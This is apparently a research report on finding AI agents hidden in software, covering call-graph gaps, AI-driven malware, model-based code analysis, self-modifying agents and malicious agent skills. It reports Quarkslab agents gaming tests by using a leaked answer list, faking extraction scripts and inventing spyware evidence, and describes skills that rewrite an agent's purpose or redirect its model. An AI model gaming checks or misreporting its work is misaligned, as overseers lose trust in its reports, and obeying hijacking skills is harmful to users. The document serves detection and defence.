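A human reader sees at once which module the program loads. Typify treats the module as unknown because its name passes through a variable. A better analyser could trace this name, much as AQtive Guard's traces model names. But no analyser can recover a name from the code if the program reads it from a settings file that the analyser doesn't have.

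In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) measured the effect of such gaps. They used Joern, an open-source code analyser, to find the functions that two Python programs could never reach from their starting points. Then they ran the programs and recorded which functions were used. The programs were asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which looks for a website's subdomains.

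| Program | Functions | Judged unreachable | Judged unreachable, but ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 134 | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r | 98 | 24 | 19 |

Most of these errors came from the ordinary way asciinema calls its commands. When it starts, it stores a class for each command, such as "record" or "play", and later calls whichever class the user has asked for. Joern's graph had no link for that call, so all the code reached through it looked unreachable. Adding four missing links would have connected 50 of the 113 functions. Agent frameworks use the same technique whenever a program gives an agent a list of functions as its tools. AgentFlow's rules exist largely to restore such links.

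The error rate can't be applied to Python programs in general, because the researchers chose these two expecting problems. Joern's graph disagreed with one other researchers had drawn by hand. Broader studies found smaller but still substantial gaps. *DyPyBench* (2024) reports that 51% of the calls observed in tests of 39 Python projects were missing from the static call graph. Many of those were calls to Python's built-in types, which an AI inventory doesn't need. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) found that static graphs typically contained about 88% of the calls that Java programs actually made.

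A scanner can list a line that calls OpenAI's library by name without knowing what leads to it, so a gap in the call graph doesn't hide that line. But gaps do harm when the scanner uses the graph to filter its results. Across the two programs, five of the six security warnings concerned functions that Joern's graph showed as unreachable, and all five functions ran. A tool that dropped AI calls in "unused" code could therefore discard a working agent. Gaps also break the links between an agent and its tools, which makes the agent look less capable than it is.

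Techniques such as reflection are fairly rare, and *Typify* suggests that most Python code doesn't depend on them much. Chen and Li examined 1,347 bugs that appeared while Python programs were loading their modules. Dynamic loading played a part in only 15, but 13 of those involved security-sensitive actions. These are counts of bugs, so they don't show how often working programs load code dynamically.

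An analyser could at least report where its call graph may be incomplete. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, collected 1,459 calls that Java programs made while running but that were missing from the graphs of three well-known analysers. They used an AI agent to trace the causes, then added warnings to the analysers at the places responsible. On programs not used in this work, the warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the missing calls. A coding agent also used these reports to rewrite some of the programs so that the analysers could follow them, and it resolved 30 of the 47 cases it tried.

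In an AI inventory, this would add a list of unresolved items, such as "line 40 loads a class whose name is in the settings". A reviewer could look up the setting in a minute. Without the warning, the inventory would omit any agent loaded by that line.

### One agent written five ways

A small example brings these limits together. Suppose a company has an agent that books meeting rooms. An employee types a request such as "a room for six on Tuesday", and the model decides when to call two tools, `list_rooms` and `book_room`. The company's developers could write it in any of these ways, all of them ordinary:

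```
# 1. Vendor library
from agents import Agent
booker = Agent(name="Room booker", model="gpt-4o",
               instructions=PROMPT, tools=[list_rooms, book_room])

# 2. Plain web request, inside a loop that runs the chosen tool
reply = requests.post("https://api.openai.com/v1/chat/completions",
                      headers=HEADERS,
                      json={"model": "gpt-4o", "messages": history,
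                            "tools": TOOLS})

# 3. Company wrapper
from acme_ai import Assistant
booker = Assistant(PROMPT, tools=[list_rooms, book_room])

# 4. Class named in configuration
module = importlib.import_module(settings["module"])
make_assistant = getattr(module, settings["class"])
booker = make_assistant(PROMPT, tools=[list_rooms, book_room])

# 5. Internal service
reply = requests.post("https://rooms.internal/ask",
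                      json={"text": request})
```

In the first version, `agents` is the import name of OpenAI's Agents SDK. In the third, `acme_ai` is the company's own library, whose code is in another repository. The fourth uses the same library, but only the settings file names it and the model, `gpt-4o`. In the fifth, another team runs the whole agent, including its tools, and the application just forwards the request.

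The table shows what each technique should find in the application's repository, judging by how the technique works. Individual products may do better or worse.

| Version | Keywords and imports | Resolved library calls | Agent graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor library | Library and model name | The call that creates the agent | The agent, its model, prompt and both tools |
| Plain web request | Web address and model name | Nothing, unless a rule covers such requests | No agent, because no framework is involved |
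| Company wrapper | Nothing | Nothing, until someone registers the wrapper | Nothing, until someone writes rules for the wrapper |
| Class named in configuration | Model name, if the scan includes the settings file | Nothing, even if the wrapper is registered | Nothing, even with rules for the wrapper |
| Internal service | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The most advanced technique gives by far the best results for the vendor library but misses the plain web request, which a simple search for `api.openai.com` would find. A company that replaced its keyword scanner with an agent graph could therefore stop detecting some agents. It is safer to run both and keep every finding from either. A scanner that includes a language model, like Cisco's, might also recognise the loop in the second version as an agent's, if it examines that file.

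Registering `acme_ai.Assistant` as an AI component solves the company wrapper problem, and with Cisco's tool this takes one entry in a settings file. It doesn't help with the fourth version, because that name doesn't appear in the code. A plain text search for `acme_ai` in all files, including settings, would find both versions. The company has to know that the wrapper exists, which it can learn by scanning the `acme_ai` repository, where the calls to OpenAI are visible.

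Scan results also depend on the programming language. If the developers had written the first version in Java, AgentFlow couldn't have analysed it, and Cisco's fixed rules would have found an import and a model name but no agent.

Scanning the application's code can't show that the internal service uses an AI agent, however good the rules for AI libraries are. The request to `rooms.internal` looks like a request to any other service in the company, and the code would be the same if a person or a fixed program handled the bookings. A scan of the other team's repository may find the agent easily, but it won't show which applications send it work. If the team bought the service from a supplier, the company may not have the service's code to scan.

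## AI that is deliberately hidden in programs, 2025 to 2026

The scanners missed some versions of the room-booking agent, although its developers never meant to hide it. Deliberate concealment is harder to study because successful cases go undetected. The best available evidence comes from malware that calls language models, since its developers usually want it to go unnoticed.

Malware is an imperfect stand-in for an unapproved agent in a company, because malware writers mainly try to hide harmful behaviour from antivirus products and may not care whether an analyst can tell that a model is involved. We also know only about the malware that somebody caught, so the known examples can't show how much went undetected.

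### The search for keys and prompts

Most malware carries its harmful code in its own file. Some malware can instead have a language model write that code once it is running, so a scanner can't match the code to a signature beforehand. In September 2025, researchers at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described how they got around this problem by searching for what a program needs in order to use a model.

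Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro explain in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* that much of this malware had API keys and prompts written directly into it. Commercial model providers generally accept requests only with a valid key, and the program needs a prompt to tell the model what to do. When both are in the file, a scanner can search for them.

Keys are easy to search for because each provider uses a recognisable format. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain `T3BlbkFJ`, which is "OpenAI" in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. The researchers wrote rules for these formats in YARA, a tool for finding patterns in files. Their year-long search of VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking, returned over 7,000 files with more than 6,000 different keys.

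*Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) reports that most of these files were harmless programs containing leaked keys. A key shows that a program may be able to call a model, but an attacker's key has the same format as anyone else's.

The researchers therefore also searched program files for text that looked like a prompt, and used a small language model to judge whether each prompt was malicious. A program that asks a model to translate a menu and one that asks it to write ransomware may contain identical-looking keys, but their prompts are very different. Cybersecurity News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* adds that the researchers looked more closely at files with several keys, since malware may carry spares.

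This led the researchers to MalTerminal, a Windows program that lets its operator choose between ransomware and a reverse shell (a connection that gives an attacker control of a machine), then gets the code from OpenAI's GPT-4. The program used an OpenAI web address that the company deprecated in early November 2023. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that MalTerminal was probably written before then and is likely the earliest known malware of its kind. If so, nearly two years passed before anyone publicly identified it. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing a company's defences.

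MalTerminal is barely an AI agent, since a person chooses the action from a menu. But the prompt search also found programs closer to the definition of an agent, including one that looks people up, one that navigates websites and one that operates a phone by analysing its screen. The method can therefore find agents as well as simpler programs that call a model.

However, the search can't show how often hidden AI leaves such traces. The researchers looked for keys and prompts, so they would have missed any program that had neither.

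### Keys that mislead and keys that expire

A later search shows more clearly how useful a key is as evidence. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, used similar rules on VirusTotal and found 647 different keys in 659 files. About 62% of the keys were for Google's Gemini models. At least 65% of the files were Android apps, in which developers often include a key for a feature such as translation or search.

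A few of the files were malicious, but even in these the key did not prove that the malware used AI. Three were copies of the password-stealing tool Mimikatz that happened to contain AI keys. Another Windows program held keys for OpenAI, Replicate and Voyage, which Fishbein thought were more likely stolen from a developer's machine than put there by the program's author to use. An inventory that counted every file with a key as an AI program would misclassify these.

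Fishbein also checked whether the keys still worked, without sending any prompts. About 99.5% did not, and the three that did were all Gemini keys from Android apps. She suspects that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel any they find. A key may help defenders identify a program, and cancelling the key cuts the program off from the model.

That second advantage is weaker if a program can use several providers. CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware that Cisco's security researchers described in September 2026, queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it chooses its next action, so if one service is unavailable, it can use the others. It steals passwords and cryptocurrency. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), it has no built-in way for a person to give it commands once it is running. That makes it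 a much clearer example of a hidden AI agent than MalTerminal.

Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, credits the discovery to CAIRN, a toolkit that searches malware for signs of AI and groups similar samples. His *Introducing CAIRN* presents it as a way to hunt for and track such programs. The discovery supports static detection, because searching for traces still worked a year after SentinelLABS had published the idea. But Fetterman had found only about nine named families in earlier public reports, some of them research demonstrations, and CAIRN added only about 20 samples. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed any use of CLOSEDQUORUM against real targets.

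### What remains when the key is gone

The argument for searching for traces is that a program that needs an AI model has to reach one somehow, and this dependence is hard to hide. Four known examples reach their models in different ways and show how much of the dependence is visible in the file.

| Program | Model | How it reaches the model | What a scan could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 | OpenAI's service, with a key in the file | Key, prompts and web address |
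| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Hugging Face's service | Prompts, web address and possibly keys |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b | A model on the infected machine | Prompts and requests to the local model |
| QUIETVAULT | Depends on the victim | An AI tool the victim has already installed | The instructions that start the tool |

LameHug became publicly known in July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team linked it to emails that impersonated government officials. The program sends fixed task descriptions to a language model, receives Windows commands in return, and uses them to collect information about the computer and search for documents.

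Analysts disagree about the program's keys. Cato Networks (2025) concluded that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, which would give a scanner many strings to match. Fishbein's overview lists no embedded key and leaves open whether the program carries a token or obtains one after it starts. If it obtains one after it starts, a search for keys would miss the program, but a search for prompts could still find it.

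PromptLock is ransomware directed by a model. Researchers at New York University built it as a demonstration, and the antivirus company ESET later identified it publicly. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes it as a small program that contains prompts where ordinary ransomware would have attack code. It sends them to a model on the same machine through Ollama, a common tool for running models locally, and the model writes scripts for each stage of the attack. PromptLock therefore needs no API key, and a monitor that watches only for connections to outside providers would miss it. However, SonicWall found the prompts in readable form in the program.

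A local model's size is also a clue to its presence. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so its file would be hard to overlook on an office laptop. According to *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026), the local models used in such attack research still need server-class hardware. Size would be a weaker clue for smaller models, and it doesn't help on a machine where people run local models for their work.

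The QUIETVAULT malware steals developers' access tokens, then has whichever AI command-line tool is already installed search for more secrets. A check of the computer would find an AI tool that the developer installed on purpose, so the evidence is in how the malware uses that tool.

In these four cases, a scanner would still have something to match if the key were removed. Prompts are the same kind of leftover data that exposed two of the disguised worms in Moser and colleagues' experiment, and they are just as easy for an author to overlook. But an author can also keep them out of the file. If the program receives only the key after it starts, a scanner can still look for the prompt and the provider's address. If the program receives the prompt later too, the file may show only that it downloads text, as much other software does.

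The model may also run entirely behind a server that the attacker controls. The program on the victim's machine then receives commands and carries them out, as remote-controlled malware has done for decades. Like the callers of the internal booking service, the file that the analyst has contains no sign of AI, although the whole system depends on a model.

Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* expects some change of this kind, noting that malware authors put keys directly in their programs "for now". A match can also be misleading, since Akamai found that some malware disguises its ordinary traffic as requests to a model. The success of key and prompt searches so far depends largely on the habits of early malware authors, so it is weak evidence that these searches would find AI hidden by a careful one.

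### Why 12 alerts out of 12 prove little about hidden agents

Figures from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, seem much more reassuring. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and checked whether they had appeared on customers' machines. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that only 12 had, and that all 12 had raised alerts. Unit 42 concluded that existing tools catch these programs the same way they catch other malware, and that "the AI component does not evade detection".

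Most of the other samples were demonstrations, files that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could have collected the money. These findings are good evidence that AI-related malware was still rare on these customers' machines, and they fit the SentinelLABS researchers' view that its use was limited and largely experimental.

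The 12 alerts are much weaker evidence about concealed agents. Unit 42 counted any program that had AI as a working part, in its delivery or in its branding. The 12 samples had these connections with AI:

| Program | Samples | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Its authors probably used a model to write some of the code |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | It posed as an AI application |
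| Oyster, which gives attackers access | 1 | Unit 42 associates its installer with AI-written code |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | It arrived at the end of an AI-assisted attack |
| A malicious Windows library | 1 | It arrived alongside AI-branded bait |

(Unit 42's text counts seven versions of FunkSec, but its list of files has eight, which is the number needed to make 12.)

Unit 42 doesn't describe any of them as calling a model while running. A program that a model helped to write runs like any other program, so ordinary tools can catch it. The result doesn't show whether those tools would detect a program like CLOSEDQUORUM, in which a model chooses the actions.

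The report appeared in August 2026, but its records from customers' machines cover only December 2024 to June 2025, ending just before Ukraine's warning about LameHug. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' move towards systems of several autonomous agents, which these records could not reflect.

Unit 42 also selected its samples by searching for the exact fingerprints (numbers calculated from a file's contents) of files that someone had already identified. A program that nobody had recognised could not be among the 405, and a copy with one changed byte would have had a different fingerprint. The finding that 12 out of 12 raised alerts is therefore a detection rate for known files, eight of which were versions of the same program. The company that reported this result also sells the products that raised the alerts.

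The Recipe Lister case shows what those products reacted to. The program had a valid digital signature from a company, which at first made it look legitimate. It then looked suspicious because few other programs at the affected organisations had the same signer, and because the file's contents looked almost completely random, which usually means that they are compressed or encrypted. A sandbox test provided the final verdict. Unit 42 lists the first two clues under behavioural analysis, although both are properties of the file that a static scanner could check. An unapproved agent that an employee wrote in plain Python would probably show neither clue.

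### Language models as readers of disguised code

Searching code for known patterns works only when the patterns are readable. A language model might do better because it can analyze the code's purpose, as a human analyst does. Several 2026 tests measured how well models analyze disguised code.

Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, put an internet address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs. They made 12 further versions of each program at different levels of concealment, for a total of 4,368 files. Five language models had to decide whether a file contained an address and, if so, report it.

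At levels 1 to 4, the researchers changed how the program looked. They encoded the address in Base64, replaced meaningful names with random ones, added useless code or rearranged the program's structure. From level 5 on, they encrypted the address with either XOR, a simple method that combines each byte with part of a key, or AES-256, a strong modern cipher. They always left the key and the decryption routine in the file.

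| Models | No concealment | Levels 1 to 4 | Levels 5 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Grok-2 | 100% | At or near 100% | Near zero |
| Command-R7B | 100% | 99% at level 1, falling to zero at level 4 | Near zero |

The models read disguised code well. Four of the five still found the address after every variable had been renamed, a change that would defeat a simple search for names. This suggests that a model used for an AI inventory could recognise a prompt in Base64 or a wrapper with meaningless function names, both of which fixed rules might miss.

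The failure on encrypted text is harder to interpret. Morales and colleagues conclude that the models recognise patterns in text and don't work through what a program does. That may be part of the explanation, but the models also couldn't run code, so they couldn't run the decryption routine as a human analyst would have. Decrypting AES-256 by hand takes thousands of small calculations, and the models were instructed to give only a short answer in a fixed format, which left no room for intermediate steps.

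Most of the models also dated from 2024, and Morales and colleagues acknowledge that newer versions had replaced some of them. Because every file contained an address, the test could not measure how often a model would report one in a file without one. About one in eight of the addresses Gemini reported was wrong, which gives some reason for concern about such false reports. Across all the models, a single invented address, 192.168.17.101, accounted for 206 errors.

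### Newer models with tools

In April 2026, researchers at the security company Elastic tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with better tools. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes the task, which was to recover the password from a small compiled program without running it. The model could use IDA Pro, a professional tool for examining machine code, and write its own scripts. The researchers produced 22 versions of the program with Tigress, an academic tool for disguising code. Two versions hung, which left 20 to assess.

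| Disguise | Versions assessed | Passwords recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One technique | 6 | 4 |
| Two techniques | 6 | 3 |
| Heavy combinations | 7 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 therefore solved 8 of the 20 (40%). The researchers then strengthened the settings for six of the disguises it had beaten. It beat all six again, although one took more than four times as long and cost 4.5 times as much.

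The zero in the last row depends partly on the budget. A second copy of the model supervised each attempt and stopped it when it seemed to be making no progress. Elastic thought that Opus 4.6 might have solved more with more money, more time and a little guidance, since the model had often worked out part of the program before the attempt ended. On average, a success cost a little over $2 and a failure more than $4. That is cheap for one suspicious file, but checking 10,000 heavily disguised files at $4 each would cost $40,000, possibly without recovering anything.

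Finding a hidden agent may also be easier than this test, because the analyst doesn't need an exact password. It may be enough to show that the program sends text to a model and acts on the reply. But the researchers told Opus 4.6 what to look for in a tiny program, whereas a scanner has to select which parts of a large program to examine.

Quarkslab, a security company that develops code protection, let agents run code. It gave Claude Code compiled programs containing hidden text and asked it to recover the text. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5. The programs were built for a different type of processor from the one in the agent's machine, but the agent could run any part of them in emulators.

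The agents found the encrypted text and the routine that decoded it, then copied out the routine and ran it. They rarely tried to untangle the disguised code. Quarkslab reports that it saw the agents bypass every protection rather than defeat it. At the time of testing, recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average.

This shows that the 2024 models' failure at level 5 of the JavaScript tests is not a general limit on what language models can do with encrypted text. In one set of Quarkslab's programs, the text was encrypted with AES-256 and the key was in the program, much as in Morales and colleagues' harder levels. A model that can only read such a file may fail, but an agent that can run code can use the decoding routine without having to understand the routine. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and the programs also differed.

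An agent that works this way does a test run as well as static detection, so a company that uses one as a scanner needs to isolate it like a sandbox.

### Reports that sound right

The reports from Quarkslab's agents were less reliable than their answers, and they sounded equally confident whether the work was real or invented. In one case, Quarkslab had accidentally left the list of correct answers in the agent's workspace. The agent found it, returned the right text and described a decryption it had never carried out. In other sessions, agents wrote scripts that were supposed to extract the text from the program but just contained the answer and printed it.

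The agents also raised false alarms. Quarkslab's test programs contained checks for tampering, some of which behave a little like malware. The agents repeatedly described the programs as spyware or as software under an attacker's remote control, and sometimes invented evidence for this. A company that relied on such a report could accuse a developer of hiding something when the program only had copy protection.

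Quarkslab called its work exploratory and published no success rate, so the work can't show how common these errors are. Its examples suggest that when an agent reports a hidden prompt in a program, a reviewer should rerun the extraction in a clean workspace and confirm that the prompt comes from the program itself.

Tests of models as malware detectors have had mixed results too. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) translated Windows programs from machine code into readable C code and asked models whether each was malicious. They found the models promising but not yet good enough to replace antivirus software. A model with extra training on malware did much better than the standard version, but its performance dropped noticeably on newer malware. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a November study of models that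 restore meaningful names and undo obfuscation, found that giving models more of the surrounding code doesn't reliably help.

Opus 5 is the newest model in these experiments, and models have been improving quickly. Opus 4.6's failures on heavy disguises in April 2026 are therefore better evidence about the cost of such work then than about what the best models can do now.

### Checking every change

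Datadog, which makes monitoring software, has used language models on a much larger scale. Its system, BewAIre, classifies every proposed change to the company's code as malicious or harmless. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, reports nearly 10,000 proposed changes a week. An early prototype raised false alarms on more than 10% of harmless changes, which would be roughly 1,000 a week at that volume. Six months of work on the prompts, test data and rules for known safe patterns cut the rate to about 0.03%, or about three a week.

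BewAIre could also detect some malicious code that had been disguised. In a real attack on tj-actions, a widely used tool, the attacker had encoded a script in Base64. BewAIre recognised that the script stole passwords and other secrets from the memory of the machine running it.

Its accuracy on a test set of several hundred changes was over 99.3%, but this figure is flattering because most of the changes were harmless. Lamb and colleagues also give a balanced accuracy of over 93.5%, which is the average of the success rates on malicious and harmless changes. If the system was right about nearly all the harmless ones, it caught about 87% of the malicious ones:

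(87% + 100%) / 2 = 93.5%

A later version works in two stages. A cheap model looks at each change and clears most of them. If it finds something suspicious, a more capable model investigates, using tools to read other files, check the author's history and look up the libraries involved. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues tested this on 690 changes in *From single pull requests to full software packages*. Accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86%, and false positives fell from 17 to none. That leaves one error, which must have been a malicious change that the system missed.

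This applies the same principle as running a second test on flagged services, and it works well here because the second model has information that the first lacked. The second model can't correct the first model's misses, because it never examines the changes that the first model clears. Datadog therefore tuned the first stage to flag changes readily.

Doutre and colleagues then applied the system to whole software packages, which are often too long for a model to read at once. The second model receives an outline of the package and opens only the files it selects. The system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages. Doutre and colleagues estimated the cost at 2.5 cents for a package of median size and about 7 cents for one larger than 90% of packages. Scanning 10,000 median-sized packages would therefore cost about $250, a tiny fraction of what Elastic's method would cost for the same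 number of disguised programs.

Datadog doesn't name the models it used, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests exactly or say how much a newer model would improve the results. Because the system looks for malicious code, it could correctly clear an unapproved agent that only sorts customer emails. A company could use the same kind of system to check whether a change adds a call to a language model, but it would need its own test set to measure how well that works.

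### Text that isn't there to read

In every case where an agent recovered encrypted text, the file contained everything needed to decrypt it. Better code reading doesn't help an agent decrypt the text if the key is somewhere else.

For example, suppose a file contains six encrypted characters, and the program receives the key, six random characters, only after it starts. One key would turn the encrypted characters into `gpt-4o`, another into `banana`, and there is a key for every other six-character text. Nothing in the file makes any of these texts more likely than the others, so even a perfect reader could not tell whether the encrypted text names a model.

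Real programs usually encrypt long texts with a shorter key, and then only one key is likely to produce anything sensible. AES-256 has 2^256 possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Understanding the surrounding code perfectly doesn't shorten that search unless the cipher or the way the program uses it has a flaw. Morales and colleagues put the keys in their files because they wanted to test whether models could follow a program, not break a cipher.

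The same applies to a prompt that the program downloads when it starts, because the file doesn't contain it in any form.

Quarkslab ran into this limit with an Android app that had to prove its identity to a server. The proof depended on information that only the server had, so the agent could not work it out from the app. The agent eventually succeeded by reading the information directly from the test server, which was running on the same computer. Quarkslab considered this cheating, but an investigator with the right to inspect the server could do the same. A company that finds an encrypted block in one of its own programs can ask the developer for the key, search the systems that supply it, or examine the program's memory after the program decrypts the block.

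## Agents that change after the scan

Even a perfect scan covers only the version of a program that the scanner read. Ordinary software changes mostly when a developer releases a new version, which the company can then scan. An AI agent can also change between releases, because it edits part of itself or because something it depends on changes on another company's machines.

A change counts as self-modification only if the running agent makes it, but all four kinds of change in the table can make an earlier scan misleading.

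| What changes | Where the new version is | Can a repository scan find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own source code | In the program's files, or only in the machine's working memory | Yes, if the new code reaches the repository and someone scans it again |
| The agent's prompts, memory or skills | In files or a database on the machine that runs the agent | Only if the repository includes them |
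| The tools that a connected server offers | On the server | No, the repository contains at most the server's address |
| The model behind an unchanged name | On the provider's machines | No, the repository contains only the name |

### Programs that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves itself by editing its source code. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

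It started with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

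After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains came from changes to the code around the language model, such as better editing tools and a way of managing long inputs, while the model itself stayed the same. An inventory of the first version would still list the right model, but its description of the agent's tools would be out of date.

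This kind of change is the easiest for a scanner to detect, because each new version is ordinary source code in a repository. Other systems leave less to scan. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which uses monkey patching (replacing parts of a program while it runs), so the files on disk can stay the same. Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey, changes its own tools while it works on a task.

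The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't edit the procedure that selects agents and maintains the archive, so the archive can be a reliable record of every version. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that newer systems, including Hyperagents, can edit the procedure that makes the changes. A company that relied on an editable procedure for its records would need a second record that the agent can't alter.

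Malware authors have also tried to write programs that rewrite themselves, with less success. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script that requests new code from Google's Gemini model to help it avoid antivirus software. In one version, the script saved Gemini's replies to a log file, but the author had disabled the function meant to update the script. Another version contained a prompt for Gemini to rewrite the whole script every hour. Google's report gives no example of a rewritten copy that worked.

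Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a device or network. But the summary of Google's report lists it among tools that "obfuscate their own code to evade detection", which matches what the malware's author planned more closely than what the evidence shows. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was still writing about "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept".

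A working version would resemble the metamorphic viruses of around 2000, except that a language model would rewrite the code. But the hourly prompt required each copy to contain the same API key and the instructions for the next rewrite. A scanner could search for both unless Gemini disguised them too. Cancelling the key would stop the rewriting.

### Changes to an agent's instructions

Many agents can install skills. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, usually called `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. People share skills on public sites such as ClawHub and SkillsMP, as programmers share software packages.

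In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found two skills on ClawHub, moltbookagent and publish-dist, that change an agent's purpose. A helper script replaces the sentence in the agent's prompt that begins "Your purpose is" with a different purpose. It also adds instructions to collect other agents' prompts and to spread the new instructions to those agents.

A scan of the skill before installation could find this script. A later scan of the company's repository would probably find nothing, because the edited prompt is on the machine where the agent runs.

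Another skill, project-init, changes Claude Code's settings so that every new session downloads and runs code from the attacker's server, even if the user never uses the skill again. The attacker can change that code without changing the setting, so finding the setting shows that there is a problem but not what the agent will run later.

### Changes on other companies' machines

A tool server can change what it offers without any change to the agent. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a case that the security company Invariant Labs disclosed, in which a tool named `get_fact_of_the_day` was modified. The tool still seemed to provide harmless trivia, but it sent the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number.

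Security researchers call it a rug pull when a tool changes after a user has approved it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the programs that connect to these servers don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Someone can approve a harmless tool in January and still be using it under that approval in March, after its behavior has changed.

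Model providers can also replace a model without changing its name. PROMPTFLUX, for example, requested `gemini-1.5-flash-latest`. The ending `-latest` tells Google to use the newest stable release, so the model could change while the script stayed the same. A scanner can flag this ending to warn reviewers that the model may change, but it can't identify which model the script will use next month.

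The substitution can also happen on the user's side. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*) found a skill called Plan Refine that redirects all requests for Claude models to an attacker's server, where a different model answers. The program's requests still name Claude. A scan of the skill or the machine's settings could find this redirection, but a change inside the provider's systems leaves no trace on the user's machine.

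### How well scanners judge new skills

If a scanner could reliably tell whether a change was harmful, a company could just scan every new skill and edit. Public skill collections are a good test of whether scanners can do this, because researchers have both scanned the skills and run them.

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026. They searched the scripts for suspicious patterns and used a language model to check the written instructions. They then ran every flagged skill in a sandbox with fake passwords and keys, and two researchers reviewed those that behaved suspiciously.

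| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Flagged by static detection | 4,287 |
| Suspicious when run | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 |

Only 3.7% of the static warnings led to a confirmed malicious skill, but this probably understates the accuracy of static detection, partly because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers later examined 413 of the flagged but unconfirmed skills and concluded that 93.2% contained harmful behaviour that the test had not triggered, for example because it depended on a certain date or type of machine. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions.

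If those proportions hold for all the unconfirmed skills, about 95% of the static warnings were right, counting dormant code as malicious. If dormant code doesn't count, the scanner's precision is 3.7%. The researchers ran the full test only on skills that the static scan had flagged, so their results can't show how many malicious skills the scan missed.

Even the 157 confirmed cases are open to dispute. The sites removed all of them after Liu and colleagues reported them. But in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same skills under a stricter definition that required evidence of harmful intent. They classified only 95 as malicious, 34 as benign, and the rest as either unclear in intent or risky but legitimate.

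The original detection method also did poorly in a later test. For *MalSkills*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) could still obtain 57 of the 157 skills, and the public version of the method detected only six of them. It detected nine of 100 malicious skills in a separate collection. Wang and colleagues point out that its makers designed it for a large survey, not as a finished detector. Their own tool, which combines static analysis with a language model, detected 92 of the same 100 and wrongly flagged five of 100 benign skills.

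They then ran their tool on 150,108 skills. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. At the false-alarm rate from the smaller test, it would have wrongly flagged about 7,500 skills instead of 220. That test used popular benign skills, which may be harder to tell from malicious ones than the average skill on a public site.

Guo and colleagues generated 3,757 candidate malicious skills, had a coding agent run each one in a sandbox, and kept the 3,214 that showed harmful behaviour. They added 703 malicious skills from public sites and 27 from other scanners' test files, for a total of 3,944. They then tested scanners on these and on 4,000 popular benign skills.

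| Scanner | Malicious skills found, all 3,944 | Malicious skills found, 703 from public sites | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

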